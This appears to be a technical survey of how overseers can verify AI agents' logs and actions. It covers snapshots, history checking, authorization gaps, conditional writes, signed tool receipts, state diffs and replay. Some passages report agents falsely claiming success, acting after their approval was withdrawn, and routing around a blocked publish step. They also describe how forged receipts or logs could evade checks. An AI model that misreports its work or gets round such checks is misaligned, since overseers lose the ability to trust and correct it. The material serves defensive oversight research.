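*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) illustrates the problem with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the sender before it sends the token and the connection afterwards, the combined record contains two tokens. If the observer records the connection before the sender sends the token and the sender afterwards, the record contains none.

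Their solution uses a special message called a marker:

1. One process records its own state. It then sends a marker to every process it can message, before sending anything else.
2. A process that receives its first marker immediately records its own state, notes that no messages were in transit on that connection, and sends out its own markers.
3. On each of its other incoming connections, the process records any messages that arrive before that connection's marker. Those messages were in transit when the process recorded its state.

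In the shop, the reference database would record 20.00, send the agent a marker, and then send it the change to 18.00. When the marker arrived, the agent would send one to the price database before receiving the change. The price database would therefore record 18.40 before the agent's price of 16.50 arrived. The snapshot would show a reference of 20.00 and a price of 18.40, which is consistent.

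The method requires each connection to deliver all messages in the order they were sent, and every process to follow the rules. A dishonest harness could delay its marker, and a phone call would bypass the markers. The snapshot may also show a state that the system never passed through, though it could have without violating any happened-before relation. Chandy and Lamport designed snapshots to find conditions that persist once they arise, such as two processes waiting for each other forever. Snapshots are much less useful for finding a price of 15.00 that lasted forty seconds, because the price may appear and disappear between snapshots.

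### Searching a history for impossible orders

An overseer who has a record of reads and writes, rather than copies of the final data, can check whether any valid order explains it. Elle does this for databases by working out which transactions must have come before others. Transaction A must precede B in three cases:

- B read a value that A wrote.
- B wrote the version that directly followed A's.
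- A read a version that B then replaced.

Elle draws these relations as arrows between transactions and looks for a cycle. If transaction A must precede B and B must precede A, the transactions cannot have run one at a time in any order.

Kingsbury and Alvaro found such a cycle in the database TiDB. Three transactions used the same list:

- T₁ read [2, 1] and added 4.
- T₂ added 5.
- T₃ read [2, 1, 5, 4].

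T₁ did not read the 5 that T₂ added, so T₁ must have come before T₂. But in the list that T₃ read, the 5 comes before the 4 that T₁ added, so T₂ must have come before T₁. This contradiction came from how TiDB handled conflicts, not from forgery. When two transactions conflicted, TiDB automatically repeated one transaction's writes and ignored the conflict.

Elle found violations in all four databases that Kingsbury and Alvaro tested. It checked histories of hundreds of thousands of transactions in tens of seconds, so it would easily handle the shop's 5,000 price changes a day.

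Lists make this analysis possible because each read reveals the order of all earlier additions. Reading an ordinary price field returns only one value, so if one transaction sets a price to 18.40 and another sets it to 16.50 without reading it first, Elle may be unable to determine which came first. An append-only price history or version numbers from the database would supply the order. Each write also needs a unique identifier, because an agent may set the same price more than once.

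Elle also looks for "garbage reads", in which a transaction reads a value that nobody wrote. To an overseer, these could indicate a missing log entry. If a customer's order shows a price of 15.00 and no recorded write produced it, either the log is incomplete or something corrupted the data. But a missing write causes no garbage read if nobody read the value it wrote. Elle assumes that its history includes every transaction, so it cannot show that the log is complete.

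Elle has other limits that matter for agents. When a request times out, Elle may not be able to determine whether it took effect. It also handles only reads of individual objects, not searches such as "find every item priced below the floor". Elle tests only whether an order is possible, so a fabricated history will pass if it is internally consistent.

### Conflicts between agents

These problems are likely to be common when several agents share data, because other agents have time to change the data while one is reasoning about it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a tool call may take milliseconds, while a model may reason for seconds or minutes between reading something and acting on it. Two agents can also cause what programmers call a lost update, in which both start from the same version of a file and save different edits, and the second save silently erases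 the first.

Lost updates can make an honest agent look dishonest. If the first agent reports that it fixed a bug but the fix is missing from the file, an overseer might conclude that the agent invented the work. In a small test in *S-Bus*, four agents wrote to the same item with no protection, and they silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test.

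*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two agents acted correctly at every step but still left the system in a bad state. One agent had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software. The other had to create a trial copy of one of those services, called geo, using whatever version geo was running.

1. The repair agent listed the faulty services and found three, including geo.
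2. The second agent read geo's version, which was still faulty.
3. The second agent created the trial copy with that version.
4. The repair agent fixed the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still faulty, which can't be explained by either agent going first. If the repair agent had gone first, the second agent would have copied the repaired version. If the second agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found and fixed the copy.

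A log of the writes alone would not be enough to explain this result, because the conflict is in what each agent read. The repair agent's list did not include the trial copy, so its search came before the copy existed. The second agent read geo's version before the repair. These two facts form a cycle, because each agent's work would have to come before the other's. Elle would miss the cycle unless the history recorded the list of services as a separate object, because the repair agent started with a search.

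Lyu and colleagues turned ten tasks from existing benchmarks into pairs that conflicted in this way and ran each pair ten times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A run passed if its final state matched the result of running the two agents one after the other, in either order. They compared several ways of coordinating the agents:

| Method | Speed compared with running agents in turn | Result |
|---|---|---|
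| No coordination | About 1.5 times | 13% of runs passed |
| Locking: an agent reserves data until it finishes | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per run, in which agents waited for each other |
| Optimistic control: an agent restarts after a conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per run and 1.83 times the token cost |
| CoAgent: an agent receives notice of a conflict and repairs its work | 1.4 times | Pass rate about 5 percentage points below running in turn, at 1.15 times the token cost |

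CoAgent's pass rate was lower because, in five of its 100 runs, the agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. CoAgent can also undo writes that were applied in the wrong order and reapply them. An overseer would need to know this because the log would contain reversals that no agent requested.

Lyu and colleagues designed every pair to conflict, so the 13% pass rate does not measure how often uncoordinated agents succeed in practice. Khan notes the same limitation in *Verified Detection*. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, the share in which an agent acted on outdated data was 1%, 35% or 100%, depending on the workload. Khan designed the workloads at both extremes to produce those results.

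In the same study, preventing these conflicts by checking for outdated reads added about 8% to token use on one workload, while locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the *S-Bus* experiments, agents planned data systems together. Without such checks, 590 of 639 saved changes were based on an outdated view of the shared data. When the server rejected changes based on old versions, none of 638 were.

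But agents working from current data can still produce contradictory work. In another *S-Bus* experiment, several agents wrote to one shared text. All the resulting texts contained contradictions when the system kept every agent's contribution, compared with 85.6% when later writes could erase earlier ones. An overseer who finds contradictions in such a text therefore cannot infer that an agent used stale data or that someone altered the history.

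## Was the action still authorized when it took effect?

Once an overseer knows the order of events, they can check whether each approval still applied when the agent used it. In the earlier stale-data example, the manager raised the shop's reference price from 18.00 to 20.00, and an agent still using the old figure set a price of 16.50, below the new floor. The agent had read a genuine permission and the log was accurate, but the situation the manager had approved had since changed.

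Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It has long existed in operating systems, where an attacker may swap a file after a program checks that it is safe to open but before the program opens it. With AI agents, the model's slow reasoning lengthens the gap between check and use, and waiting for a person's approval can stretch it to hours. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that several kinds of vulnerability arise because systems check authorization once and then trust it indefinitely.

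### How often does the gap appear?

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined tasks from AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, messaging and office work. They excluded tasks about prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66 of 97. They labelled a task vulnerable if, in its reference solution, one call read some data and a later call assumed the data had not changed. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. The label means only that a change between the two calls could have caused harm.

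They tested three countermeasures with GPT-4o:

- Prompt rewriting rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring uses a list of risky pairs of tools, which a model prepares in advance, and stops the agent before it completes one. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
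- Tool fusing combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model does not pause between the two calls. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from eight runs to five if each task ran once. The average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The true share of vulnerable runs was probably much higher, both before and after, because Lilienthal and Hong used the monitor to detect vulnerabilities in this test. They had labelled 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable by hand, and a monitor that finds 14% of those 55 would flag about eight, or 12% of 66.

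More recently, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, changing the page while the agent was working. In one test, the user asked the agent to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had checked it. All ten agents failed every test in which a value changed or a time limit expired. Three coped when a button moved or an advertisement covered it, because they selected page elements by identity instead of screen position.

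Adding a warning about page changes to one agent's instructions did not help. Jiang and colleagues then added a program that watches the page while the model plans and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. The share of test cases in which the agent acted on an outdated page fell from 100% to 0%. The test counts a cancelled action as a success, so this result does not show that the agent finished its tasks. Harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also cause a cancellation. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click because browsers cannot do both in a single step.

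### Does it help to tell the agent?

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested whether agents stop when their authority lapses. Five models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test program withdrew the approval or changed a condition. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change.

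| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked the others. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol most because that model used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

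Without a signal, the agents could detect only 14 of the 36 changes using their ordinary tools. An overseer who finds that an agent acted after its approval lapsed therefore cannot conclude that the agent ignored the withdrawal. Even a well-informed agent can lose its authority just after its last check, so the final check has to happen outside the agent.

### Checking and changing in one operation

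A stronger method gives that check to the system that stores the data. It needs an approval specific enough for a program to test. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes a way of coordinating coding agents, an approval is a single-use receipt for one version of the work, and any new version makes it invalid. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also ties approvals to the version of the rules behind them. In the shop, an approval for the 16.50 price could contain these fields:

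| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Actor | The pricing agent |
| Exact action | Set this item's price to 16.50 |
| State version | Price version 41, when the price was 18.40 |
| Rule version | Pricing rule version 7, with a reference of 18.00 and a floor of 16.20 |
| Limits | One use |
| Expiry | 12:05:00 |

The change then goes through these steps:

1. The approval system signs the approval and gives it a unique number.
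2. The agent sends the approval to the shop's database with the price change.
3. The database locks the price, the pricing rule and the approval's status, so that nothing else can change them.
4. It verifies the signature, compares each field with the request and the current data, and confirms that nobody has used or withdrawn the approval.
5. If everything matches, it sets the price to 16.50, raises the price version to 42, marks the approval as used and logs the versions it checked. Otherwise, it leaves the price alone and logs the refusal.
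6. It releases the locks.

Steps 3 to 6 form one indivisible operation, often called a conditional write, so no other change can come between the check and the new price. This guarantee is stronger than that of PunkGo's approval step, after which the agent carries out the action itself.

| What happened after the approval | Price version | Rule version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | 7 | Accepted |
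| The manager raised the reference to 20.00 | 41 | 8 | Refused: the floor is now 18.00 |
| Another agent changed the price | 42 | 7 | Refused: the approval was for a change from 18.40 |
| The manager withdrew the approval | 41 | 7 | Refused: the approval is no longer valid |
| The harness sent an accepted request again | 42 | 7 | Refused: the approval has already been used |

The same method settles the original dispute over whether the manager lowered the reference before the agent set the price. If the agent's request reaches the database first, the database still has rule version 6, with a floor of 18.00, and refuses the request. If the manager's change arrives first, the database accepts the price and logs rule version 7. The overseer can tell from the log which arrived first, without comparing clocks.

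In the fourth row, both versions still match, so a database that checked only versions would accept the price. Santos-Grueiro tested this weakness with agents that fixed bugs and published the corrected software. The test program withdrew permission to publish but left the published software unchanged. When the publishing service checked only the software's version, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published all 12 releases that had lost approval. Every release passed its tests, so checking the code alone would have found nothing wrong. When the service also checked the approval in the same operation, it blocked all 12. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a test environment for which it had separate permission.

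A single approval also has to pass all the checks. Suppose the manager approves 16.50 at price version 41, another agent changes the price, and the manager approves 16.50 again at version 42 but then withdraws the second approval. Neither approval is valid now, because the first names an old version and the second was withdrawn. A program that runs each check separately across all approvals might still accept the change, because the first approval is active and the second names the current version.

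The versions must cover everything the rule depends on. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent nine credits of a daily limit of ten. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit from different accounts. Both requests pass a check against the same total, and the team spends eleven. The accounts' versions reveal no conflict because the agents use different accounts. In a test with 256 transfers and room for 50, systems without coordination allowed about 80. When their system protected the shared budget during each check and transfer, exactly 50 succeeded.

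### Does the approval cover what the agent actually did?

An approval can also fail without any delay if it describes the action too loosely. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the approver had not seen. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it, such as an edit to an approved script. The advisories show that these failures occur in real software, but not how often, because 13 of them concern one product.

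Even an exact request can have effects it does not mention. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe an agent that marks an invoice as paid, which causes the database to add a notification nobody approved. Their program, EffectMatch, makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed and compares the list with what the application approved. If they differ, it cancels all the changes. On 206 public tasks, it allowed every correct run and prevented every incorrect change the researchers tested. It works only for effects it can observe and hold back.

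### Delegation and late revocation

A single database can check an approval and change a price in one step, but many organisations keep approvals in a separate service, whose records the database cannot lock. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permit that the approval service issues for one exact change and the database uses up when it makes that change.

A reservation can remain valid after the manager withdraws the approval it was based on. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the database may accept it up to τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issued it. For a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, this limit is 11 seconds. If the manager withdraws the approval one second after the service issues the reservation, the agent could still change the price ten seconds after the withdrawal.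 Shorter reservations reduce this risk but may expire before a slow agent can use them.

The shop therefore has to define when a withdrawal takes effect. Suppose the manager clicks "withdraw" at 12:00:00, the agent's price takes effect at 12:00:02 and the withdrawal reaches the database at 12:00:03. The price is a breach if withdrawals count from the click but not if they count from their arrival at the database, so an overseer who chooses the rule after an incident also decides whether the agent committed a breach. Counting from arrival is easier to verify because the database's log shows the order, but it gives the agent a few more seconds of authority.

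Delegation adds approvals that someone can withdraw. If the pricing agent asks a helper agent to update one category, the helper's permission depends on the pricing agent's, which depends on the manager's. Rashidi describes "lingering authority", in which a permission for one subtask remains valid after the subtask ends. PORTICO, one of the systems in the survey, addresses this by cancelling each permit as soon as its subtask finishes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* proposes checking the whole chain of permissions again when the action takes effect. If the manager has withdrawn the pricing agent's authority by then, the database also refuses the helper's change. To verify this later, the overseer needs a record of every permission in the chain, not only the helper's.

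### Actions that nobody can make conditional or undo

An email takes effect on somebody else's server, which will not check the shop's approvals before accepting it. The shop's database can check the approval and place the message in an outbox as one operation, and a separate program can check again just before sending. Holding the message for five minutes gives the manager time to reconsider and stop it. Withdrawing the approval after the program sends the message has no effect on it.

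*Matoi* (Wang, 2026) makes the same distinction between changes a system controls and requests to an outside provider. For an outside request, an overseer can establish that the approval was valid at the last check before sending, but not that it was valid when the provider acted.

A lost reply creates further uncertainty because the payment may still have gone through. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats the outcome as undetermined and requires the caller to look up the original request by its identifier instead of sending a new one. Zhang and colleagues also mark the approval as used before sending the request, so that a crash cannot make it valid again. This avoids double payments, but some payments may not go out until a person or program investigates.

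### StateMirror

Many commands that coding agents run have no conditional form either. StateMirror, which Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built for coding agents, tests the assumptions behind an action just before the agent carries it out. If an agent proposes to run a script, StateMirror works out what the command requires, such as an existing file or an installed software package. It then checks those requirements in the live environment without changing anything. It warns the agent if a requirement is not met, and lets the action proceed if it cannot tell.

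Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed coding runs. Human reviewers had judged that 1,401 of these actions rested on false assumptions. StateMirror caught 1,011 of the 1,401 (72.2%) and raised 64 false alarms, so 94.0% of its warnings were correct. It scored 0.817 on F1, a measure that combines these two rates, and the best of three language models doing the same job scored 0.604. StateMirror's median check took 1.5 milliseconds, while the models took 14 seconds or more.

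In live runs, the agent's first replacement command after a warning worked in 45 of 46 cases. Across 79 tasks that triggered a warning, blocking the faulty commands reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 tasks with or without the blocking.

The 1.5 milliseconds is how long the check takes, not the length of the gap between the check and the command. Another program could delete the file during that gap. StateMirror also tests whether an action is possible, not whether anyone has authorized it. An agent about to delete the wrong customer's file would pass the check because the file exists.

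In *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Heo and colleagues (2026) address this kind of mistake by having the agent look for evidence against its own action. In their example, an agent splitting a dinner bill confirms the amount and the guest list but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. On a difficult set of tasks in personal apps, their method had a success rate of 84.7%, compared with 69.8% for the best alternative. The extra checks make mistakes less likely, but they still come before the action, so the state can change before the action takes effect.

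### The cost of exact matching

The checks add little delay. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, approving, reserving and making a change typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total. The larger drawback is that the checks also block harmless actions. When 16 agents tried to change the same item at once, the first change created a new version and the service refused the other 15. When each agent changed a different item, all of them succeeded if their reservations lasted ten seconds. The service also refused some changes because somebody had edited a field that the agent had never read.

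How much this matters in the shop depends on what each version number covers. If one number covered the whole catalogue, any price change would invalidate a pending approval. At the shop's usual rate, about 17 other price changes would occur if the manager took five minutes to approve a request. Giving each item its own number would avoid most of these refusals.

Wang's system also tracks which data an approval decision depends on. In one example, an agent prepares a refund of $73 when the limit is $80. A change to the dashboard's colours does not affect the decision, so the earlier analysis remains usable. If the limit falls to $40, the system refuses the unchanged request. In tests with scripted tools, reusing earlier analysis reduced total processing by only 1.8% to 3.5%, so the main benefit is fewer needless refusals. A developer may leave out data that matters, and the system will then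 accept an action it should have refused.

Reserving what an approval depends on can also keep the approval valid while a person decides. Peng and Wu's system can set aside part of a budget until the manager answers, while unrelated work continues. But nobody else can spend that money in the meantime, even if the manager eventually says no.

The manager could instead approve a range, such as any price from 16.20 to 18.00 while the reference stays at 18.00. The agent could then respond to competitors all day without asking again. But if the manager approved the range with 200 units in mind, the approval also permits a price of 16.20 when only five are left. An overseer can confirm that the price was within the range, but not that the manager would have agreed to it with so little stock. The manager could add a minimum stock level to the approval, but only if they anticipate that stock might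 change.

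## Does the record match what happened in the outside system?

An approval for a price of 16.50 permits the agent to set that price, but does not show that it did. Suppose the harness sends the price to the online marketplace and the connection drops. The harness logs "price set to 16.50", signs the entry and adds it to a witnessed log. But the marketplace never processed the request and still lists the item at 18.40. The entry is false, even though the approval is valid and nobody has altered the entry.

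The signature shows only that those words were signed with the harness's key. The marketplace's record is stronger evidence, because the marketplace would have made the change and the harness cannot write to the marketplace's records. Zhu and Cai likewise treat a persuasive transcript as weaker evidence than a verified final state across repeated trials.

### Who signs a receipt

The tool or system that handles a request can issue a receipt, which is a signed statement of what it did. How much the receipt proves depends on who holds the signing key.

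| Who signs | What a valid receipt rules out | Who could still forge one |
|---|---|---|
| The program that runs the agent | The model invented the tool call | Anyone who controls that program, including the operator |
| A separate program between the agent and the tool | The model or the harness invented the call | Anyone who controls the separate program, usually the operator |
| The service that received the request | The agent or its operator invented the call | The service, or anyone with its key |

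Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the receiving service should sign, because an agent may be compromised and its operator may want to hide what it did. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent calls the service and presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the result, the time, and the outcome (success, error or denied).
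4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then signs it.
5. It publishes the receipt in a public log that independent witnesses check.

The owner later finds the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the contents. Because a receipt contains only a hash of the request, the owner also needs the original request to confirm that the receipt covers this item at 16.50.

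On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to a public log. At that rate, an overseer could check receipts for the shop's 5,000 daily price changes in under two seconds.

Someone who steals a service's key can sign false receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore rejects any receipt that reached the log after the key was revoked, since the thief cannot backdate the arrival time. It still accepts forgeries that arrived between the theft and the revocation.

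Receipts do not make a record complete. An action that bypasses every participating service produces no receipt, and a log that holds twenty receipts matching a query could return only ten, all of which would pass every check. The main practical obstacle is adoption. Figuera acknowledged in a May 2026 draft that no service had adopted the protocol and that services had little reason to.

### Matching a claim to a receipt

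Suppose the agent claims it set the item's price to 16.50. The overseer has to find a receipt for that action and confirm that its details match the claim.

| What the overseer finds | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| A successful change of this item to 16.50 | Supports it |
| A successful change of a different item | Does not support it |
| A request that the service refused | Contradicts it, unless another attempt succeeded |
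| A request that the service received before crashing | Leaves it undetermined, because the price may have changed |
| No receipt | Leaves it unsupported, because the agent may have made no request or made one outside the receipt system |

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) automates this comparison. A separate program passes requests between the agent and its tools, and signs a receipt for each request with a key that neither the agent nor the tools can read. Each receipt records whether the tool ran the request and whether the call succeeded. A second program looks for claims of completed actions in the agent's message and checks their type, number and details, such as file names, against the receipts. Only successful calls can support a claim. If a tool crashes partway through, the receipt records that the call ran but did not succeed, even though the change may have taken effect.

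In 40 test calls that included errors, refusals and crashes, the receipts recorded the right outcome every time. Interpreting the agents' messages was harder. In 60 live runs, the program caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 accurate reports. An overseer would therefore have to review many accurate reports to find the false ones.

An agent could also reuse a genuine receipt to support a second, false claim. Maxwell's system gives each call an identifier and can tie receipts to one session and limit their age. Its log checker rejects duplicate identifiers and receipts from other sessions.

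Sello's receipts don't include a unique identifier for each action. Instead, the owner treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same key, token, action type, request hash, result hash and time, to the nearest second. Under this rule, the owner could mistake two identical payments made within the same second for one. The owner would also accept a second receipt for the same payment if the service gave it a later time. The owner could tell these cases apart if the service recorded a unique number for each action when carrying it out.

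### The Tool Receipts study

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tested receipts that the agent's own harness signs. The harness calls the tool and gives the model the result and a receipt identifier, but not the signing key. For each claim in its answer, the model cites a receipt and labels the claim, for example as a direct tool result or an inference. A checker compares the claim with the receipt. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the checker flags the claim. If the agent reports finding nothing, the receipt must record zero results.

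The test used 1,800 prepared scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 contained accurate answers, and Basu inserted an error into each of the other 1,200.

| Inserted error | Scenarios | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 200 | 94.2% |
| A claim that the tool found nothing when it had found something | 200 | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's result | 200 | 89.1% |
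| A wrong number of results | 200 | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | 200 | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 200 | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types of error average 87.2%, and the two figures should match because each type has the same number of scenarios. The checker wrongly flagged 4% of accurate answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The best alternative, a classifier that looked for signs of false claims in the response, detected 68% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of accurate answers.

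Invented sources were the hardest to catch because the checker had to fetch the cited page again, and the page might have changed or become unavailable. Detecting an inference presented as fact depended partly on the model labelling its own claims honestly. Claude models provided these labels about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%.

The inserted errors matched the categories that the checker was built to find, so real errors may be harder to detect. According to Basu's published formula, each receipt's signature covers its identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, but does not directly cover the number of results or the extracted facts, which the checker uses. Someone who can edit a stored receipt could therefore change "three results" to "five" without invalidating the signature. An overseer would have to count the results in the original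 output, whose hash is signed, to detect the change.

Basu's harness uses the same secret key to create and check signatures, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This is acceptable for catching a model's mistakes, but not for convincing an outsider who distrusts the operator.

### Comparing the state before and after

An overseer without receipts can compare copies of the outside system from before and after the agent's run. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, used this method to test nine models on 224 office tasks. The agents worked in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, which handle messages, files, projects and schedules. After each run, a program compared the database tables with their earlier contents and sorted the differences into three groups:

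- Added rows, which exist only in the later copy.
- Deleted rows, which exist only in the earlier copy.
- Modified rows, which have the same identifier in both copies but different contents.

Each task came with a list of expected changes and a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. A run passed only if it made every expected change and no others. An agent that sent the right message but also deleted an unrelated file would fail. Without documentation for the services, the models passed between 29% and 76% of tasks.

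The comparison does not depend on the agent's account. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files in a Box "hub". It tried a different feature, received empty replies and reported success. The run failed because the agent had not made the expected changes.

Pysklo and colleagues could attribute every difference to the agent because each run had its own copy of the services, which only the agent could change. Many people and programs can change a live shop's data, so the overseer in the example below compares copies from 12:00 and 12:10 and then looks up each change in the database's own event log.

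| Data | 12:00 | 12:10 | Events in the database's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference price, item A | 20.00 | 18.00 | The manager set it to 18.00 |
| Price, item A | 18.40 | 16.50 | The pricing agent set it to 16.50 |
| Price, item B | 12.00 | 11.50 | A second agent set it to 11.50 |
| Price, item C | 9.00 | 8.00 | None |
| Price, item D | 25.00 | 25.00 | The pricing agent set it to 24.00, then an employee restored 25.00 |

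The two copies differ in four places. The pricing agent caused only one of those differences, and the manager and the second agent caused two more. No event explains the change to item C, so the overseer should investigate it without assuming that the pricing agent was responsible. The comparison also misses the pricing agent's change to item D, because someone reversed it before the second copy was made.

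To separate the changes this way, the agent needs its own account, and the database has to record which account made each change, along with the old and new versions. Automatic effects also need a link to their cause, so the overseer can trace a notification to the price change that triggered it.

### Replaying the price history

Replay tests a whole sequence of events. The overseer starts with a trusted snapshot, applies the logged events in order, and compares the result with the actual state. The snapshot could be trusted, for example, because a witness signed its hash before the disputed changes. It must also be consistent across databases, or the replay will start from a state that never existed.

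Suppose the snapshot contains a price of 20.00 at version 40. The database then accepts four new prices, ending at version 44: 19.50, 16.50, 18.40 and 18.90. The table shows what a replay would reveal about different possible agent logs.

| Agent's log | Result of replay | Actual state | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four prices | 18.90, version 44 | 18.90, version 44 | They match |
| No entry for 16.50 | 18.90, version 43 | 18.90, version 44 | An entry is missing |
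| A fifth price, 17.90, which the database refused | 17.90, version 45 | 18.90, version 44 | The log contains a change that did not take effect |
| 18.00 instead of 16.50 | 18.90, version 44 | 18.90, version 44 | They match, although the log is false |

The version number reveals the missing entry even though the final price is correct. It does not help in the last row, because the log has the right number of changes and later prices overwrite the false one. To catch this error, the overseer needs evidence of the price at version 42, such as a receipt or the database's own history.

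If the log recorded the size of each change instead of the new price, the error would carry through to the final price. The price was cut by 3.00, from 19.50 to 16.50. If the log recorded a cut of 1.50 instead, the final price calculated from the log would be 20.40, which does not match the database.

### PeerReview and accountable virtual machines

Replay can also test whether a machine ran the software it was supposed to run. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, developed a method for networks whose members do not trust each other:

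1. When one machine sends a message to another, it signs a commitment to its own log entry for that message.
2. The recipient logs the message with that signature and returns a signed acknowledgement. A machine therefore cannot invent a message from an honest sender.
3. Other machines, assigned to check this one, periodically request its log.
4. They start a trusted copy of its software from a logged snapshot and supply the same inputs.
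5. They compare the copy's outputs with those in the log.

The software must be deterministic, meaning the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs. Any difference from the expected outputs then proves that the machine didn't follow the software. But a machine that seems to ignore a message is only suspected, because the network may have delayed its reply.

PeerReview required programmers to adapt each application. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues removed this requirement in *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010) by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. Their system recorded every unpredictable input, including the exact point where each interruption occurred, so an auditor could repeat the entire run.

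"Accountable Virtual Machines" used the online game Counterstrike as a test case and concluded that replay would expose all 26 cheats examined. Replay would detect four of them however they were implemented. For example, a player with unlimited ammunition fires more shots than the real game allows. The other 22 might escape detection if they were redesigned to work outside the virtual machine, for instance as a device that aims by sending false mouse movements. Recording reduced the game's frame rate by 13% and produced about 148 MB of compressed logs per hour.

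The auditor does not have to trust the recording software, because no false recording can make the genuine game produce an impossible result. But replay uses the genuine software as the standard of correctness, so it cannot reveal bugs in that software. A pricing program that wrongly permits a price of 15.00 will permit it again during the replay.

### Why the log must contain the model's output

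These methods do not transfer directly to an AI agent. *AUDITA* (2026) notes that a language model has no reference implementation that defines its correct behaviour, and that its output varies. A hosted model can give different answers even at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding in the calculations and to how the provider groups requests from different users. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed random seed does not guarantee the same answer from a remote service either.

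If the shop's model chose 16.50 yesterday and chooses 16.80 when the overseer repeats the request, the difference does not show that anyone falsified the log. So the harness has to record the model's output during the original run, and the replay has to use the recorded output. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the system stores each reply under a hash of the full request, including the instructions and tool definitions. When the replay produces the same request, the system supplies the recorded reply without calling the model.

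Replaying a run with its recorded results makes exact repetition possible. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replayed six recorded failures 20 times with identical results and no model calls. Recording added 23 microseconds to each call to a model or other unpredictable component, though the model calls in the test were simulated. *NovaFabric* has a replay mode that reruns an agent's program and also takes model and tool results from the record.

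Such a replay can show that the harness handled the recorded replies correctly, but not that the replies were genuine. If someone adds a false tool reply to the record, such as "price updated to 16.50", the replay will reproduce it without error. The overseer still has to compare the agent's requests with receipts or with the actual state of the database.

A failed replay can also have an innocent cause. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the saved code from 71 unsuccessful runs in AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, without calling a model. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed outputs, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68.

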